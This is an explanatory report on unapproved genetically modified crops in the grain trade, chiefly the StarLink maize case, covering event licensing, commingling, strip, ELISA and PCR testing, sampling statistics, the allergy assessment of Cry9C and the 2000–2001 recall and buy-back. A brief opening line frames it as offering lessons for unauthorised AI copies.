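# Unapproved genetically modified crops in trade: StarLink, Bt10 and LL601, and their lessons for unauthorised AI copies

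## How unapproved crops enter the grain trade and how they are detected

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants that carry genes inserted in a laboratory, most often to let the plant resist insects or survive a weedkiller. By 2008 they made up about 80% of the maize (corn) and 92% of the soybeans that US farmers planted, according to *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Many governments require approval before anyone may sell such a crop, but several times since 2000, crops without the necessary approval have turned up in food or export cargoes. The best-documented cases are StarLink maize in 2000, Bt10 maize in 2004 and LL601 rice in 2006. In each case, companies and regulators had to find a crop that reproduces and looks just like approved varieties, remove it from a national supply, and decide when to stop looking. Unauthorised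 copies of AI models pose a broadly similar problem, and the crop cases show how such a search goes in practice.

### What a licence covers

Regulators approve genetically modified crops one event at a time. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Events*, a teaching page, defines an event as the insertion of a particular foreign gene at a specific place on a chromosome. The insertion happens once, in a single cell that grows into a whole plant, and every descendant of that plant carries the gene in the same place. The developer cannot predict where the gene will land, so a second attempt with the identical gene produces a different event. FAO, the United Nations food agency, lists each event under its own code, and the European Union requires a separate authorisation for each, as *Can GM soybean be reliably quantified after screening?* explains. Two events can therefore make the same protein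 and look alike in the field even though only one is legal.

Approval also depends on the use. In the United States, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) assesses whether the plant could harm other plants and oversees field trials. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates pesticides, including those that a plant makes in its own tissues. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is responsible for most food safety and holds voluntary consultations with developers. EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink® Corn* (2008) explains that the agency generally sets permitted residues for specific types of food. EPA can therefore allow a plant-made pesticide in cattle feed but not in bread, as it did with StarLink, a maize that makes an insecticidal protein called Cry9C.

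Many genetically modified crops are never approved for sale. GAO found that USDA issued more than 13,000 permits and notifications for field releases between 1987 and 2007, but had received only 113 petitions to deregulate a crop by July 2008 and had granted 73 of them. If a developer drops a crop after testing it, the crop has no approval anywhere, but its seed may still exist.

Grain can also become unapproved by crossing a border. In the United States, StarLink maize was legal as animal feed but not as food. Japan had not approved it for any use, yet was buying 30% of US maize exports, according to *StarLink™ Corn Controversy*, a report to the US Congress (Segarra and Rawson, 2001).

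### From the seed bag to the package

Such distinctions are hard to keep in the grain trade. Maize is sold in bulk by grade, so one farmer's load is interchangeable with the next. Grain from different farms and varieties mixes at almost every step, which the trade calls commingling.

Contamination can begin in the seed. The FDA reported in January 2001 that Cry9C had appeared in some seed of non-StarLink varieties. A farmer who sows impure seed multiplies the impurity, since one kernel grows into a plant that bears hundreds. Bt10 spread through seed that its developer had misidentified.

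Wind carries maize pollen to neighbouring plants, whose kernels can then carry the inserted gene. StarLink growers agreed to treat all maize within 660 feet (about 200 metres) of the crop as if it were StarLink. Segarra and Rawson put the StarLink harvest of 2000 at 54 million bushels and the maize from these buffer strips at another 30 to 40 million. Seed left in the ground can also sprout the next year as a volunteer plant among a different crop. This happened in 2002 with maize that ProdiGene had engineered to make a pharmaceutical protein. Harvesters collected it by mistake and it went into a silo with soybeans, where USDA inspectors found it and ordered the lot destroyed before anyone sold it.

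After harvest, varieties can mix because trucks, augers and conveyor belts retain some grain in their corners. *Sampling for the Detection of Biotech Grains* (2000), a paper by USDA's grain inspection agency, GIPSA, advised handlers who wanted to keep varieties apart to clean this equipment between loads or reserve it for one kind of grain. Grain left in a sampling probe can also distort test results. If ten GM kernels, weighing about 3 grams, fall from the probe into the next 2,000-gram sample, that sample will appear to contain 0.15% GM maize even though the load it came from contains none.

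The truck's first stop is usually an elevator, a storage site where deliveries from many farms go into shared bins. Once a small amount of unapproved grain is mixed in, nobody can send it back as a separate load. Pooled storage also carries the problem from one year to the next. In late 2000, US elevators still held 1.8 billion bushels of the previous year's maize, close to a fifth of that harvest. The grain then goes by railcar or barge to a mill or an export ship, and each transfer combines lots again.

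Wet milling, which yields syrup, oil and starch, removes virtually all the protein from maize, according to the EPA. Dry milling keeps the protein and produces meal for foods such as corn bread and taco shells. Because the meal goes into many packaged foods, the FDA concluded that the best place to stop Cry9C was at the mill's intake rather than in shops.

GAO counted six releases of unapproved GM crops into the US food or feed supply, or into crops meant for it, between 2000 and 2008. The causes of the two rice releases were never determined. Outside parties, not the developer or the government, found four of the six through testing. Most of the officials, growers and industry representatives GAO asked correctly expected more such releases. *Long-term monitoring of GMOs in EU food and feed*, a 2026 multi-country survey, reported 98 samples, mainly of feed, containing GM material that the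 EU had not authorised.

### Why a trace is enough

These quantities matter commercially because of zero tolerance, a rule under which any detectable amount of an unapproved event makes a shipment illegal. In US law, this rule follows from the ban on selling adulterated food, which includes any food containing residue of a pesticide for which the EPA has set neither a permitted level nor an exemption. Cry9C was exempt only in animal feed, so any amount in human food was illegal. The EU in principle applies the same rule to all unauthorised events, as *Strategies for Traceability to Prevent Unauthorised GMOs (Including NGTs) in the EU* sets out. The one exception, which does not extend to seed, allows animal feed to contain up to 0.1% by mass of an event whose authorisation is pending or has expired.

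Zero tolerance applies whether or not an unapproved crop is dangerous. GAO found no evidence that any of the six American releases had harmed people or animals. The EPA had been unable to rule out that StarLink's Cry9C might cause allergies, but US agencies soon declared the traces of Bt10, both rice events and a maize called Event 32 safe, because they closely resembled crops the agencies had already reviewed. The rice traces still disrupted trade. When USDA announced in August 2006 that traces of an unapproved rice had reached the commercial supply, several leading importers banned certain varieties of American rice or demanded new tests, putting an export trade worth $1.3 billion at risk. So much was at risk because grain is pooled. If one kernel in a thousand makes a cargo illegal, the seller stands to lose the value of the whole cargo.

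No test can measure zero, and GIPSA (2000) warned in its guidance on sample sizes that a negative result does not guarantee that a lot is free of the trait. In practice, a lot meets the zero-tolerance rule if the test used finds none of the trait in the sample taken. A buyer who adopts a more sensitive test or takes a bigger sample therefore tightens the rule without any change in the law.

### Strips, plates and PCR

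The cheapest test is the strip test, which works much like a home pregnancy test. The Federal Grain Inspection Service's *Testing for StarLink™ Corn* (2002) describes the procedure. An inspector grinds about 800 kernels (229 grams) in a blender for half a minute, adds water, shakes the jar, and stands a strip in half a millilitre of the liquid for five or ten minutes, depending on the brand. One red line shows that the strip has worked. A second red line shows that the protein is present, but not how much of it there is.

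In 2000 a test strip cost $5 to $7 and could detect one StarLink kernel in 400. Within months GIPSA had validated kits that could detect one in 800. The Iowa State University Seed Lab's *Quality Price List* (2025) lists a strip test for one maize trait at $30 and a set covering nine proteins at $110. These are laboratory fees, whereas elevator staff ran the StarLink strips on site, so the prices do not show that strips have become more expensive.

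An ELISA plate test also uses antibodies to detect a protein, but a technician runs it in the wells of a plastic plate, and it can measure the amount of protein. A 2003 University of Wisconsin comparison listed a price of $75 to $100 and a wait of two to four days. Iowa State now charges $86 for most single proteins. One plate kit for Cry9C could detect one kernel in 2,400 with a rapid procedure and one in 10,000 with a slower one. The Canadian Grain Commission's fee list for 2026–27, *Analytical testing services*, includes an ELISA for herbicide-tolerant soybeans at C$673.94 for a single sample. That test gives only a positive or negative result at a threshold of 0.3%, which is less sensitive than a good strip test.

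PCR, the polymerase chain reaction, tests for DNA instead of protein by copying a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. Segarra and Rawson wrote in 2001 that it cost hundreds of dollars, took up to several days and could find one StarLink kernel in 100,000. Commercial laboratories now quote a less sensitive limit. FoodChain ID's *Analytical Chemistry Sample Submission Forms* give 0.01%, or one in 10,000, and ask for 3 kilograms of maize to reach it. The Canadian Grain Commission charges C$567.81 to check a soybean cargo sample for up to ten events and C$301.12 to measure the amount of one, and the work takes two to four days. An elevator manager has to decide about a truck in the time it takes to drive from the scale to the dump pit, so PCR suits ships and finished foods better than incoming trucks.

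The three tests differ in what they detect as well as in price and sensitivity. Strips and plates detect a protein regardless of which event produced it. For example, one strip in the Wisconsin list reacts to a herbicide-tolerance protein found in both a GM soybean and a GM maize. If an approved and an unapproved event produce the same protein, no antibody test for that protein can distinguish them.

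PCR can identify a particular GM event, but only in its most specific form. *An integrated strategy involving high‐throughput sequencing to characterize an unknown GM wheat* distinguishes three levels of test. An element-specific test looks for a piece of DNA that many GM crops share, such as a genetic switch taken from the cauliflower mosaic virus. A construct-specific test looks for a particular combination of such pieces. An event-specific test looks for the junction between the inserted DNA and the plant's own, which is unique to one event. European laboratories screen for the common elements first, because running every event-specific test on every sample would be unworkable, and then run the event-specific tests that the results point to. A signal that no authorised event can explain suggests an unauthorised one but does not prove it, because the elements come from natural organisms,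 and a plant infected with the virus may carry the same DNA.

To design an event-specific test, a laboratory needs the DNA sequence at the junction. To check that the test works, it needs reference material, meaning seed or flour known to contain the event. The developer normally has both. The EU requires developers to supply a detection method when they apply for approval, and *Method validations*, a list kept by the EU's reference laboratory, EURL GMFF, held 195 such dossiers in October 2026. This works well for crops whose developers want to sell them in Europe, but it doesn't provide a test for an event that nobody has submitted. *ALF*, a paper on identifying unknown events, gives this as the reason for a general lack of specific tests for unauthorised crops. Importers, for example, at first had no test for Bt10.

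German inspection results give an idea of how often identification fails. Between 2017 and 2021, official laboratories found GM papaya in 37 of 1,015 papaya samples, according to *GMO analysis results from official food control laboratories in Germany*. The laboratories identified the event in four. In the other 33 they recognised only the construct, which showed that the fruit was illegal but not which event it carried.

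### How many kernels to test

Even a perfect test finds only what is in the sample, and nobody can grind up a whole barge. Suppose a share *p* of the kernels in a lot is unapproved. A kernel drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* kernels are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one unapproved kernel is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For StarLink the FDA recommended that mills test 2,400 kernels from each lot, about 690 grams. If 0.19% of the lot is StarLink, the chance that all 2,400 are clean is 0.9981^2400, or about 1%, and the mill catches the lot 99% of the time. If the share is 0.01%, the chance of a clean sample is 0.9999^2400, or about 79%. The mill then catches the lot only about 21% of the time. The FDA published a long table of the chances of missing a contaminated lot. Turned round into chances of catching one, some of its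 rows read:

| Unapproved share of the lot | 400 kernels | 800 kernels | 2,400 kernels | 4,800 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 21.3% | 38.1% |
| 0.05% | 18.1% | 33.0% | 69.9% | 90.9% |
| 0.10% | 33.0% | 55.1% | 90.9% | 99.2% |
| 0.19% | 53.3% | 78.2% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |

The formula does not include the size of the lot. As long as the lot is far larger than the sample, testing 2,400 kernels is as informative for a barge as for a truck.

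The mill cannot grind all 2,400 kernels together, however, because a strip is reliable only down to one StarLink kernel in 800. A single StarLink kernel in 2,400 would be present at a third of that concentration, and the strip might well stay blank. The mill therefore divides the sample into three lots of 800, so that even one StarLink kernel is concentrated enough to detect, and tests each lot with its own strip. If any of the three is positive, the whole load goes to animal feed or industrial use. Splitting the sample does not weaken the test statistically, because three clean lots of 800 are exactly as probable as one clean lot of 2,400.

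If three strips are all negative, a mill can be 95% confident that the load contains no more than 0.13% StarLink, and 99% confident that it contains no more than 0.20%, according to the inspection service's table. Lowering these limits quickly becomes expensive because it requires testing many more kernels. GIPSA's version of the formula, solved for the sample size *n*, gives 4,603 kernels for a 99% chance of detecting a share of 0.1%, and about 46,000 kernels for the same chance of detecting 0.01%. The larger sample is some 13 kilograms of maize and requires 58 strips for every load.

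All of this assumes that the unapproved kernels are scattered evenly through the lot. The FDA thought this reasonable if inspectors sampled properly, for instance by probing a load in 24 places and mixing the samples. But GIPSA pointed out that a lot made up of several smaller ones can be layered. *Representative sampling of large kernel lots II* reanalysed field data on soybean shipments and found large sampling errors in measurements of GM content. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as what careful sampling can achieve, and taking a few scoops from the top of a layered barge would be less reliable.

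Repeated testing also makes detection more likely. The plan that the United States and Japan agreed in November 2000 called for StarLink tests at inland shipping points, again on barges and railcars, and finally at the export port. A lot with 0.01% StarLink has a 79% chance of passing any one test of 2,400 kernels, but only about a 49% chance of passing three independent ones. An exporter could therefore hold two valid negative certificates for a cargo that then fails the third test. False positives are a separate problem at such low levels.

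## StarLink maize: from a feed-only licence to a food recall

StarLink was the trade name of several maize hybrids that produced Cry9C, a protein that kills the European corn borer and some other insect pests of maize. The gene for Cry9C came from *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt), a soil bacterium. Plant Genetic Systems, the first owner, submitted the maize to the EPA in 1997. The rights passed to AgrEvo and then to Aventis CropScience, a French and German company that sold the hybrids through several seed firms.

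### A protein that no test could clear

The EPA's only concern about Cry9C was that people might become allergic to it. Food allergy develops in two steps. First, a person eats a protein and their immune system becomes primed against it (sensitisation). A later meal containing enough of the same protein can cause anything from a mild itch to anaphylactic shock. As late as 2008, EPA scientists wrote that there was no definitive method for predicting which new proteins would cause allergies, and no established animal test. They relied instead on whether the protein resembles a known allergen, how large it is, and whether it survives heat, acid and digestive enzymes. Some allergens lack one or more of these features.

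The evidence on whether Cry9C could cause allergies was mixed. Its sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, matched no known allergen. But it withstood heat and broke down slowly in imitation stomach fluid, and the results of an animal study also suggested a possible problem. Durability matters because the immune system can react only to sizeable pieces of a protein, and these are more likely to reach the gut if the protein survives cooking and digestion.

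Cry9C also lacked the history of use that earlier insecticidal proteins in GM plants had. All the earlier ones registered by the EPA had already been used in bacterial sprays, and people had eaten some of them without apparent harm. Cry9C's developers had altered the natural protein to make it harder for enzymes to break down, according to the FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel's *Assessment of Scientific Information Concerning StarLink Corn* (2000), a report by outside scientists who advise the EPA on pesticides. Experience with the natural protein was therefore a poor guide to the altered version.

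Plant Genetic Systems first asked the EPA to allow Cry9C in all food and feed. Two months later, in November 1997, it asked for a temporary exemption for animal feed alone, which the EPA granted in May 1998. The agency reasoned that human allergy was the only open question, and that people could safely eat meat, milk and eggs from animals fed on StarLink. The maize was also expected to control serious pests better, so the agency judged that its benefits outweighed its risks as long as it stayed out of human food. This licence is called a split registration because it permitted feed and industrial uses such as ethanol but not food.

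Segarra and Rawson noted in their report to Congress that such licences were common for chemical pesticides. But a chemical licence names the crops on which farmers may use the product, and spraying one crop leaves the others untreated. The StarLink licence divided a single crop, yellow maize, by whether animals or people would eat it.

The EPA made the company responsible for keeping the two streams apart, and the company passed the duty on to farmers. Under the 2000 grower agreement, farmers promised to send the StarLink harvest, and maize from the 660-foot buffer around it, to domestic feed or industrial use, and to keep both out of food and export channels. Aventis said that growers had to sign the agreement and that seed-bag labels carried the same instructions.

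The feed licence was meant to be a first step. AgrEvo applied for food approval in November 1998, after the first harvest. In February 2000 the EPA asked its advisory panel whether Cry9C was an allergen, and the panel could find no evidence either way. The EPA still had not decided on the application when StarLink turned up in food that September.

### A small crop in a very large supply

Farmers planted 9,018 acres of StarLink in 1998, 247,694 in 1999 and 350,420 in 2000. Even in 2000, StarLink made up only 0.43% of the country's maize, and its share never exceeded 1.5% in any state.

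How the maize escaped from its permitted uses remains partly unclear. Van Wert (2000) conceded only that it had happened "through means not well known" in *Revised updated safety assessment*, Aventis's safety case to the EPA. One likely route was misdirection by growers. From an Aventis survey of farmers, the EPA assumed that 1% to 40% of the 1999 StarLink crop had not gone to feed or industry. That range is too wide to show much more than that some farmers had not followed the agreement. The buffer strips were another weak point, since they added 47% to the StarLink area and held ordinary-looking maize.

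The agreement bound the farmer but not the grain elevators, which had no official way to check for StarLink until USDA's grain inspectors published a validated testing procedure in December 2000. By then, farmers had harvested the last of three StarLink crops.

Once StarLink reached a grain elevator, mixing multiplied the amount of grain that contained it. Aventis's safety case describes a 400-bushel truckload going into a small 10,000-bushel bin. Because grain settles in layers and flows out through the middle, the load does not spread through the whole bin, and the company estimated that the StarLink in it would be diluted three to five times. It counted at least seven such steps between the farm and the food factory. If each step diluted the StarLink threefold, its final concentration would be less than one two-thousandth of the original.

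Aventis presented this dilution as reassuring, and for health it was, because each person would eat less Cry9C. Under a zero-tolerance rule, however, dilution makes the legal problem larger. Because a strip test can detect one StarLink kernel in 800, mixing one bushel of StarLink into other maize can, in principle, produce 800 bushels of detectably illegal grain. In 1999 StarLink occupied 0.32% of the US maize area. If its harvest had spread evenly through the national supply, about one kernel in 310 would have been StarLink, and practically every load would have failed the test. Most loads passed because the mixing was uneven.

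By July 2001, companies had identified and diverted more than 400 million bushels of maize containing some Cry9C, according to EPA's *Assessment of Additional Scientific Information Concerning StarLink Corn* (2001). The agency thought most of it probably dated from 1999, when the StarLink harvest was about 38 million bushels, roughly a tenth of the amount diverted.

Test results from 2001 also show that StarLink, grown on less than half a percent of the land, had reached a far larger share of the grain. In April and August, about 9.5% of the grain tested under the company's monitoring programme was positive. USDA's own tests that year reached a high of about 14%. At dry mills, fewer than 5% of truckloads were positive, probably because elevators had already screened some of the grain. None of these figures comes from a random sample of the national supply, so they cannot be converted into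 a national total.

The estimates from the autumn of 2000 were much weaker. Aventis maintained that about 12% of that year's crop, or 9.6 million bushels including buffer maize, might be in food illegally. Experts at Iowa State University thought a large proportion of the maize in Iowa's elevators might contain traces of StarLink. The advisory panel heard several estimates of how much StarLink had left farms before the end of September, which differed by a factor of about ten. No one could trace the 1999 crop, which some suspected was the main source of the StarLink then in food. The panel saw no substitute for sampling the grain as it came out of the bins.

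### The recall

A coalition of groups opposed to agricultural biotechnology, rather than the company or the government, discovered traces of StarLink DNA by ordering tests of Kraft-brand taco shells from grocery shops in Washington, D.C. The *Washington Post* reported the result on 18 September 2000. Kraft confirmed the finding with its own check and recalled all its taco shells from grocery shops four days after the story appeared.

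On 26 September Aventis told its distributors to stop selling StarLink seed for the 2001 season. Three days later it agreed with the federal agencies to buy up the 2000 harvest and direct it to permitted uses. On 12 October it asked the EPA to cancel the registration. Once the EPA had accepted the request, selling or distributing the seed for planting became illegal.

Within two weeks StarLink had been found abroad too. On 24 October the Consumers Union of Japan announced that it had found StarLink in snack foods and animal feed. In early November South Korea, the second-largest buyer of American maize, found traces in imported taco shells and recalled maize products. Other American retailers had also withdrawn goods by then, and that month the FDA recalled more than 300 maize products.

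The first tests had detected DNA, and people disagreed about what this proved. A positive PCR result shows that a manufacturer used StarLink maize, but cooking may have destroyed the Cry9C protein. Aventis reported finding no Cry9C in taco shells. The advisory panel was not convinced, because no laboratory had yet validated a method for measuring small amounts of Cry9C in cooked food. An antibody test for the intact protein may miss protein that heat has changed, and the changed protein can still cause allergic reactions.

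On 25 October, Aventis (2000) asked the EPA to permit Cry9C in food for four years, the time it thought the remaining maize might take to pass through the food system. The company argued that Cry9C was not an allergen and that, even if it were, people were eating too little of it for too short a time to be harmed. The EPA put both claims to its advisory panel on 28 November.

### A medium likelihood and a low probability

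The panel found a "medium likelihood" that Cry9C was a potential allergen, but a "low probability" that the amounts in the American diet would cause allergic reactions. These findings are compatible because the first concerns only the protein's properties, while the second also accounts for how much of it people were eating.

To judge the protein itself, the panel used six risk factors:

- resistance to acid
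- resistance to protein-cutting enzymes
- a size typical of allergens
- sugars probably attached to the protein
- an immune response in Brown Norway rats, a laboratory strain
- signs that the protein enters the rats' blood intact after they eat it

A protein with one to three of these features would count as a low risk, and one with four or five as a medium risk. A high rating required at least three of them and a resemblance to a known allergen. Cry9C met all six to some degree but resembled no known allergen, so the panel rated it a medium risk.

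Aventis disputed several of these points, saying that the Cry9C in StarLink carried no attached sugars and broke down at the acidity of a normal human stomach. The panel replied that the protein had broken down only in very acid conditions, like those in an empty stomach, whereas people eat maize as part of a meal. Its only evidence for the sugars was indirect, a difference in weight between the natural and the engineered protein. The panel also acknowledged that there was no definitive evidence that the six factors predict allergies, and that no one had validated the rat as a model for human food allergy. Its "medium" rating was therefore an expert judgement, to which it attached no numerical probability.

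The evidence on dose was firmer. A bushel of pure StarLink contained about a third of a gram of Cry9C, roughly the weight of a single kernel. Most maize processed for food in the United States goes through wet milling, which removes the protein, and there were no StarLink varieties of white maize, which had a growing market. The panel calculated that of the roughly 1.5 billion bushels processed for food each year, only the equivalent of about 112 million could carry Cry9C into food, and StarLink made up only a small part of those.

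The EPA had deliberately estimated exposure on the high side. It calculated that 99.9% of Americans ate less than 57 micrograms (millionths of a gram) of Cry9C a day, while Aventis's estimates were about seven times lower. They disagreed mainly about how widely grain was mixed. Aventis assumed that it was mixed nationally, while the EPA worked state by state, which gave higher concentrations in places such as Iowa. The panel considered the EPA's method defensible but its result probably much too high.

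Aventis also argued that Cry9C was very unlikely to become an allergen because there was so little of it. It made up only 0.0129% of the protein in StarLink grain, whereas the main allergen in a food usually makes up more than 1%. The panel agreed that this was the usual pattern but did not treat it as a rule, because scientists had characterised few food allergens and had started with those in the foods that most often cause reactions. Some children react to foods that they do not regularly eat, and some babies develop food allergies while fed only on breast milk, presumably from traces of what their mothers eat. The low concentration therefore made Cry9C less likely to sensitise anyone, but it could not show that the protein was harmless.

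### The search for an allergic reaction

By then some people believed that StarLink had made them ill. The panel reviewed 34 reports and judged that at least seven described genuine allergic reactions to a meal. Another seven were doubtful, and 20 were very unlikely to be allergic. Nobody knew whether any meals had contained Cry9C. The panel gave top priority to testing these people's blood, since antibodies against Cry9C would show that it could sensitise humans.

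The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had begun work in late October at the FDA's request. CDC's *Investigation of Human Health Effects* (2001) describes how the agency picked out cases from the FDA's reports of 51 people who had fallen ill after eating maize products. The investigators counted anyone who had symptoms of anaphylaxis within an hour of eating, or a rash, hives or a swollen mouth within 12 hours. They also counted vomiting, diarrhoea or cramps within 12 hours if nobody else at the meal had the same symptoms, since shared illness suggests an infection. These rules excluded 23 people, 12 of them because their companions had also been ill.

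The investigators interviewed 24 of the 28 who remained. The group ranged in age from 5 to 74 and came from 15 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Ten had fallen ill within an hour, 19 had sought medical care, and two had been hospitalised. Seventeen gave blood samples.

An FDA laboratory then developed an ELISA plate test for IgE, the class of antibody that causes immediate allergic reactions. If a blood sample contained IgE against Cry9C, the well holding it would absorb more light. The CDC sent the 17 samples under code numbers, so the laboratory could not identify them, along with two sets of comparison samples. Six came from people with multiple allergies, to check that high levels of IgE did not by themselves produce a positive result. Another 21 had been stored since before 1996, so they came from people who could not yet have eaten StarLink. A sample counted as positive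 if its reading was more than two and a half times the average for these older samples.

In the first run, the highest reading from anyone who had reported a reaction was 0.107, well below the threshold of 0.245. Two further runs gave the same result, and a University of Maryland laboratory found very similar patterns in the same set of samples. The method seemed to work, because it detected IgE in people with known allergies to cats, grass or peanuts and reacted strongly to blood from goats that researchers had immunised against Cry9C.

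The main weakness was the lack of a positive human control. Nobody had a blood sample from a person known to be allergic to Cry9C, so no one could show that the test would detect the allergy. The CDC added that very low levels of IgE could have escaped detection, and that some people have food allergies without any detectable IgE. It concluded that it had found no evidence that Cry9C caused the reactions, but could not completely rule this out.

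The environmental group Friends of the Earth objected that the sample was too small, that the test was questionable, and that the study neglected infants, children and farm workers (reproduced in GMWatch's *Problems with StarLink allergy study*). The first objection has some merit. If Cry9C had caused one in twenty of such reactions, a group of 17 would contain no true case about 42% of the time, so even a perfect test would have found nothing. The study could therefore have missed an uncommon allergy, though it would probably have revealed a common one if the test worked as intended.

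The complaints were also uncertain evidence of allergy. Doctors confirm fewer than 40% of self-reported food allergies when they test them properly, and reports tend to rise after publicity. But the panel noted that hardly anyone would have thought to blame maize before the news broke, so earlier reactions might have gone unreported.

The food tests were consistent with the blood tests. The FDA examined 11 products that complainants had kept or could identify, and found no StarLink DNA in ten. The eleventh tested positive, but that sample came from a different lot, which the FDA had collected from a shop. Of the ten products tested for Cry9C protein, none was positive and one was inconclusive.

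Two stronger investigations were possible. One was to test people with heavy exposure, such as the workers who had bagged StarLink seed. The EPA regretted that Aventis had left them out of its blood study. The other was a food challenge, in which a doctor gives a patient either the suspect food or a harmless imitation, and neither knows which it is. The panel thought this was the only way to be certain, and Aventis itself recommended it, but nobody had done one by July 2001. *StarLink Corn* (2002), a commentary in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, argued that regulators should require developers to provide valid tests, because neither enforcement nor health monitoring can work without them.

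The panel had expected a highly potent allergen to produce visible reactions within a few years, and the EPA knew of no report between 2001 and 2007 that reliably linked an allergic reaction to Cry9C. This was mildly reassuring, but people were eating far less of the protein by then, so the lack of such reports is better evidence that the remaining traces were harmless than that Cry9C could never have caused an allergy.

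### Why the EPA set no safe level

In April 2001 Aventis asked for a legal limit of 20 parts per billion of Cry9C in processed food, in place of its four-year exemption. In raw grain, that concentration corresponds to about one StarLink kernel in 800, the lowest level the approved strip tests could detect. This limit would have legalised traces too small for the strip tests to detect.

The company now had better data. It had made foods entirely from StarLink and measured how much Cry9C survived processing. From these measurements, and assuming that mills were rejecting any grain that failed a strip test, it estimated that 99% of Americans ate less than 0.39 micrograms of Cry9C a day. The EPA had put the figure at 25 micrograms the previous November. When the panel met again in July, it warned that the true value could be several times higher than 0.39, because the company's measurements might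 have missed some of the protein in cooked food. It also noted that there was no estimate for infants who ate a lot of maize.

The amount was clearly small, but the panel could not say what amount would be safe. US law allows a residue in food only if there is a "reasonable certainty" that it will do no harm. Toxicologists can look for a dose of most chemicals that has no effect, but the panel knew of no reliable threshold for food allergens, either for sensitising a person or for triggering a reaction in someone already sensitised. Published estimates of the dose of one milk protein that sensitises people ranged from a billionth of a gram to several thousandths of a gram.

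Aventis had proposed comparing Cry9C with peanuts, which are among the most potent food allergens known. The company argued that people should be safe if they were eating far less Cry9C than the amount of peanut protein that sets off a reaction. The panel had already rejected this argument in November because sensitive people differ enormously from one another, the same person may react to different doses at different times, and there was no basis for converting a dose of one allergen into a dose of another.

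The panel therefore kept both of its earlier findings and declined to recommend a limit. A low probability of harm across the whole population did not amount to reasonable certainty of no harm for the most sensitive people. On 27 July 2001 the EPA announced that the evidence did not support a legal limit for StarLink in human food (International Information Programs, *Science Panel Says "StarLink" Protein Is Potential Allergen*, 2001). It considered wet-milled products such as syrup and oil no risk to public health so long as the maize used did not contain significant levels of StarLink. But any detectable Cry9C remained illegal in meal, tortillas and taco shells.

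## Removing StarLink from the maize supply, 2000 to 2008

When the removal began in late September 2000, most of that year's StarLink was still on farms that Aventis could in principle identify. The 1999 harvest had already gone into elevators, mills and shops. The programme therefore bought the 2000 crop at the farm and relied on testing to find what remained of the 1999 crop.

### Buying back the 2000 crop

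Under the agreement of 29 September, USDA bought the maize from farmers and Aventis reimbursed USDA. Farmers received 25 cents a bushel more than the 2 October price of $1.9925. The offer also covered maize from the buffer strips, and the National Corn Growers Association (2000) urged farmers to sign up before the 6 October deadline. Farmers with livestock could feed the maize to their own animals instead.

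*StarLink Corn Containment Program* (Gadsby, 2001) described Aventis's progress up to 10 April 2001. The seed companies' lists of growers had many errors, but publicity and the prospect of payment led farmers to come forward. By then Aventis had identified 3,291 StarLink growers and 2,079 neighbours whose fields lay partly inside the buffer strips. It had also found 502 farmers whose other hybrids appeared to contain a little Cry9C. The programme controlled 105 million bushels from all these sources. Farmers were to feed 26 million to their own livestock, and the other 79 million were to go to approved buyers under supervision. Legal outlets were plentiful, since animal feed took about 60% of American maize and some ethanol plants could use the grain.

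Aventis told the press that it had contained 99% of the grain grown from StarLink seed, but this figure included grain that it had located and not necessarily kept out of food. Growers reported harvesting 49.1 million bushels from StarLink seed, and 6.35 million of these, or 13%, had left the farm before the programme started. Aventis had traced all but 30,000 of those 6.35 million bushels to particular elevators, and it counted the traced grain as contained. But 2.5 million bushels had gone to elevators that did not handle only feed and industrial maize, and the company was still checking what had happened to them.

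Segarra and Rawson collected early estimates of the cost, which ranged from $60 million to $100 million for about 80 million bushels. USDA and Aventis raised their estimate to more than $100 million as the volume grew, according to a press digest by the farm news site CropChoice. These forecasts presumably allowed for income from reselling the grain as feed, because buying 80 million bushels at $2.24 each would cost about $179 million, of which the premium was only $20 million.

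### Filtering out the 1999 crop

Gadsby acknowledged that the buy-back was not designed to capture StarLink from 1999. By January 2001, buyers had processed or consumed about 70% of the 1999 crop. Japan tested 19 shipments between September and December 2000, probably almost all of them 1999 grain, and found Cry9C in 14. Gadsby calculated that if a fifth of the 1999 StarLink harvest had entered general trade and mixed with ordinary maize at one part in 100, it would have affected 750 million bushels, about 7% of the maize in the commodity system.

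Aventis first used farmers' records to work out which elevators had received StarLink. Elevators and their customers did not think this was enough, so the company began handing out free test strips and had supplied 1.7 million by April 2001. The FDA urged dry mills and makers of tortilla dough to screen their yellow maize, because the buy-back might have missed some StarLink and elevators might still hold grain from 1999.

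An elevator that diverted a load that tested positive for StarLink could claim its costs from Aventis. The company paid only if the elevator documented that the grain had reached a permitted use, such as animal feed, and it required claimants to test future deliveries. This gave elevators a reason to report StarLink instead of quietly blending it with other maize. But *StarLink's Impacts on the Farm Economy*, by the advocacy group IATP, objected that no third party monitored the reimbursements. The main evidence that grain had gone to feed was therefore paperwork from the businesses Aventis was paying.

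Finding the grain was also much quicker than disposing of it. By 20 March 2001, elevators had identified 437 million bushels of mixed maize. Only 94 million of those had been fed to animals or moved to approved destinations, and the other 343 million were still in storage.

In November 2000 Aventis announced plans to sell its crop-science division, and IATP feared that elevators, farmers and taxpayers would be left with the remaining costs. Aventis later transferred its interest in StarLink to a separate company, StarLink Logistics, which kept paying and was still supplying test strips in 2008.

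The new company also ran the Quality Check Program, a database of test results from more than 400 mills, elevators and other sites. At first, sites had reported only positive tests to Aventis, so it could not calculate what share of the grain was failing. According to *Assessing Exposure to Cry9C Protein in StarLink Corn* (Petersen and Barraj, 2005), a study by the consultancy Exponent for StarLink Logistics, the company reimbursed testing costs only if a site reported its results to the database. This made the database fairly complete even though reporting was voluntary.

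### Keeping StarLink out of the next crop

The removal would not have lasted if farmers had sown StarLink again in 2001. Aventis and its partners had 27,057 bags of unsold StarLink seed. They fed the untreated seed to livestock and set out to burn the rest, which was coated with chemicals, by 1 May. Aventis also destroyed field trials in Hawaii and Puerto Rico before the plants could shed pollen.

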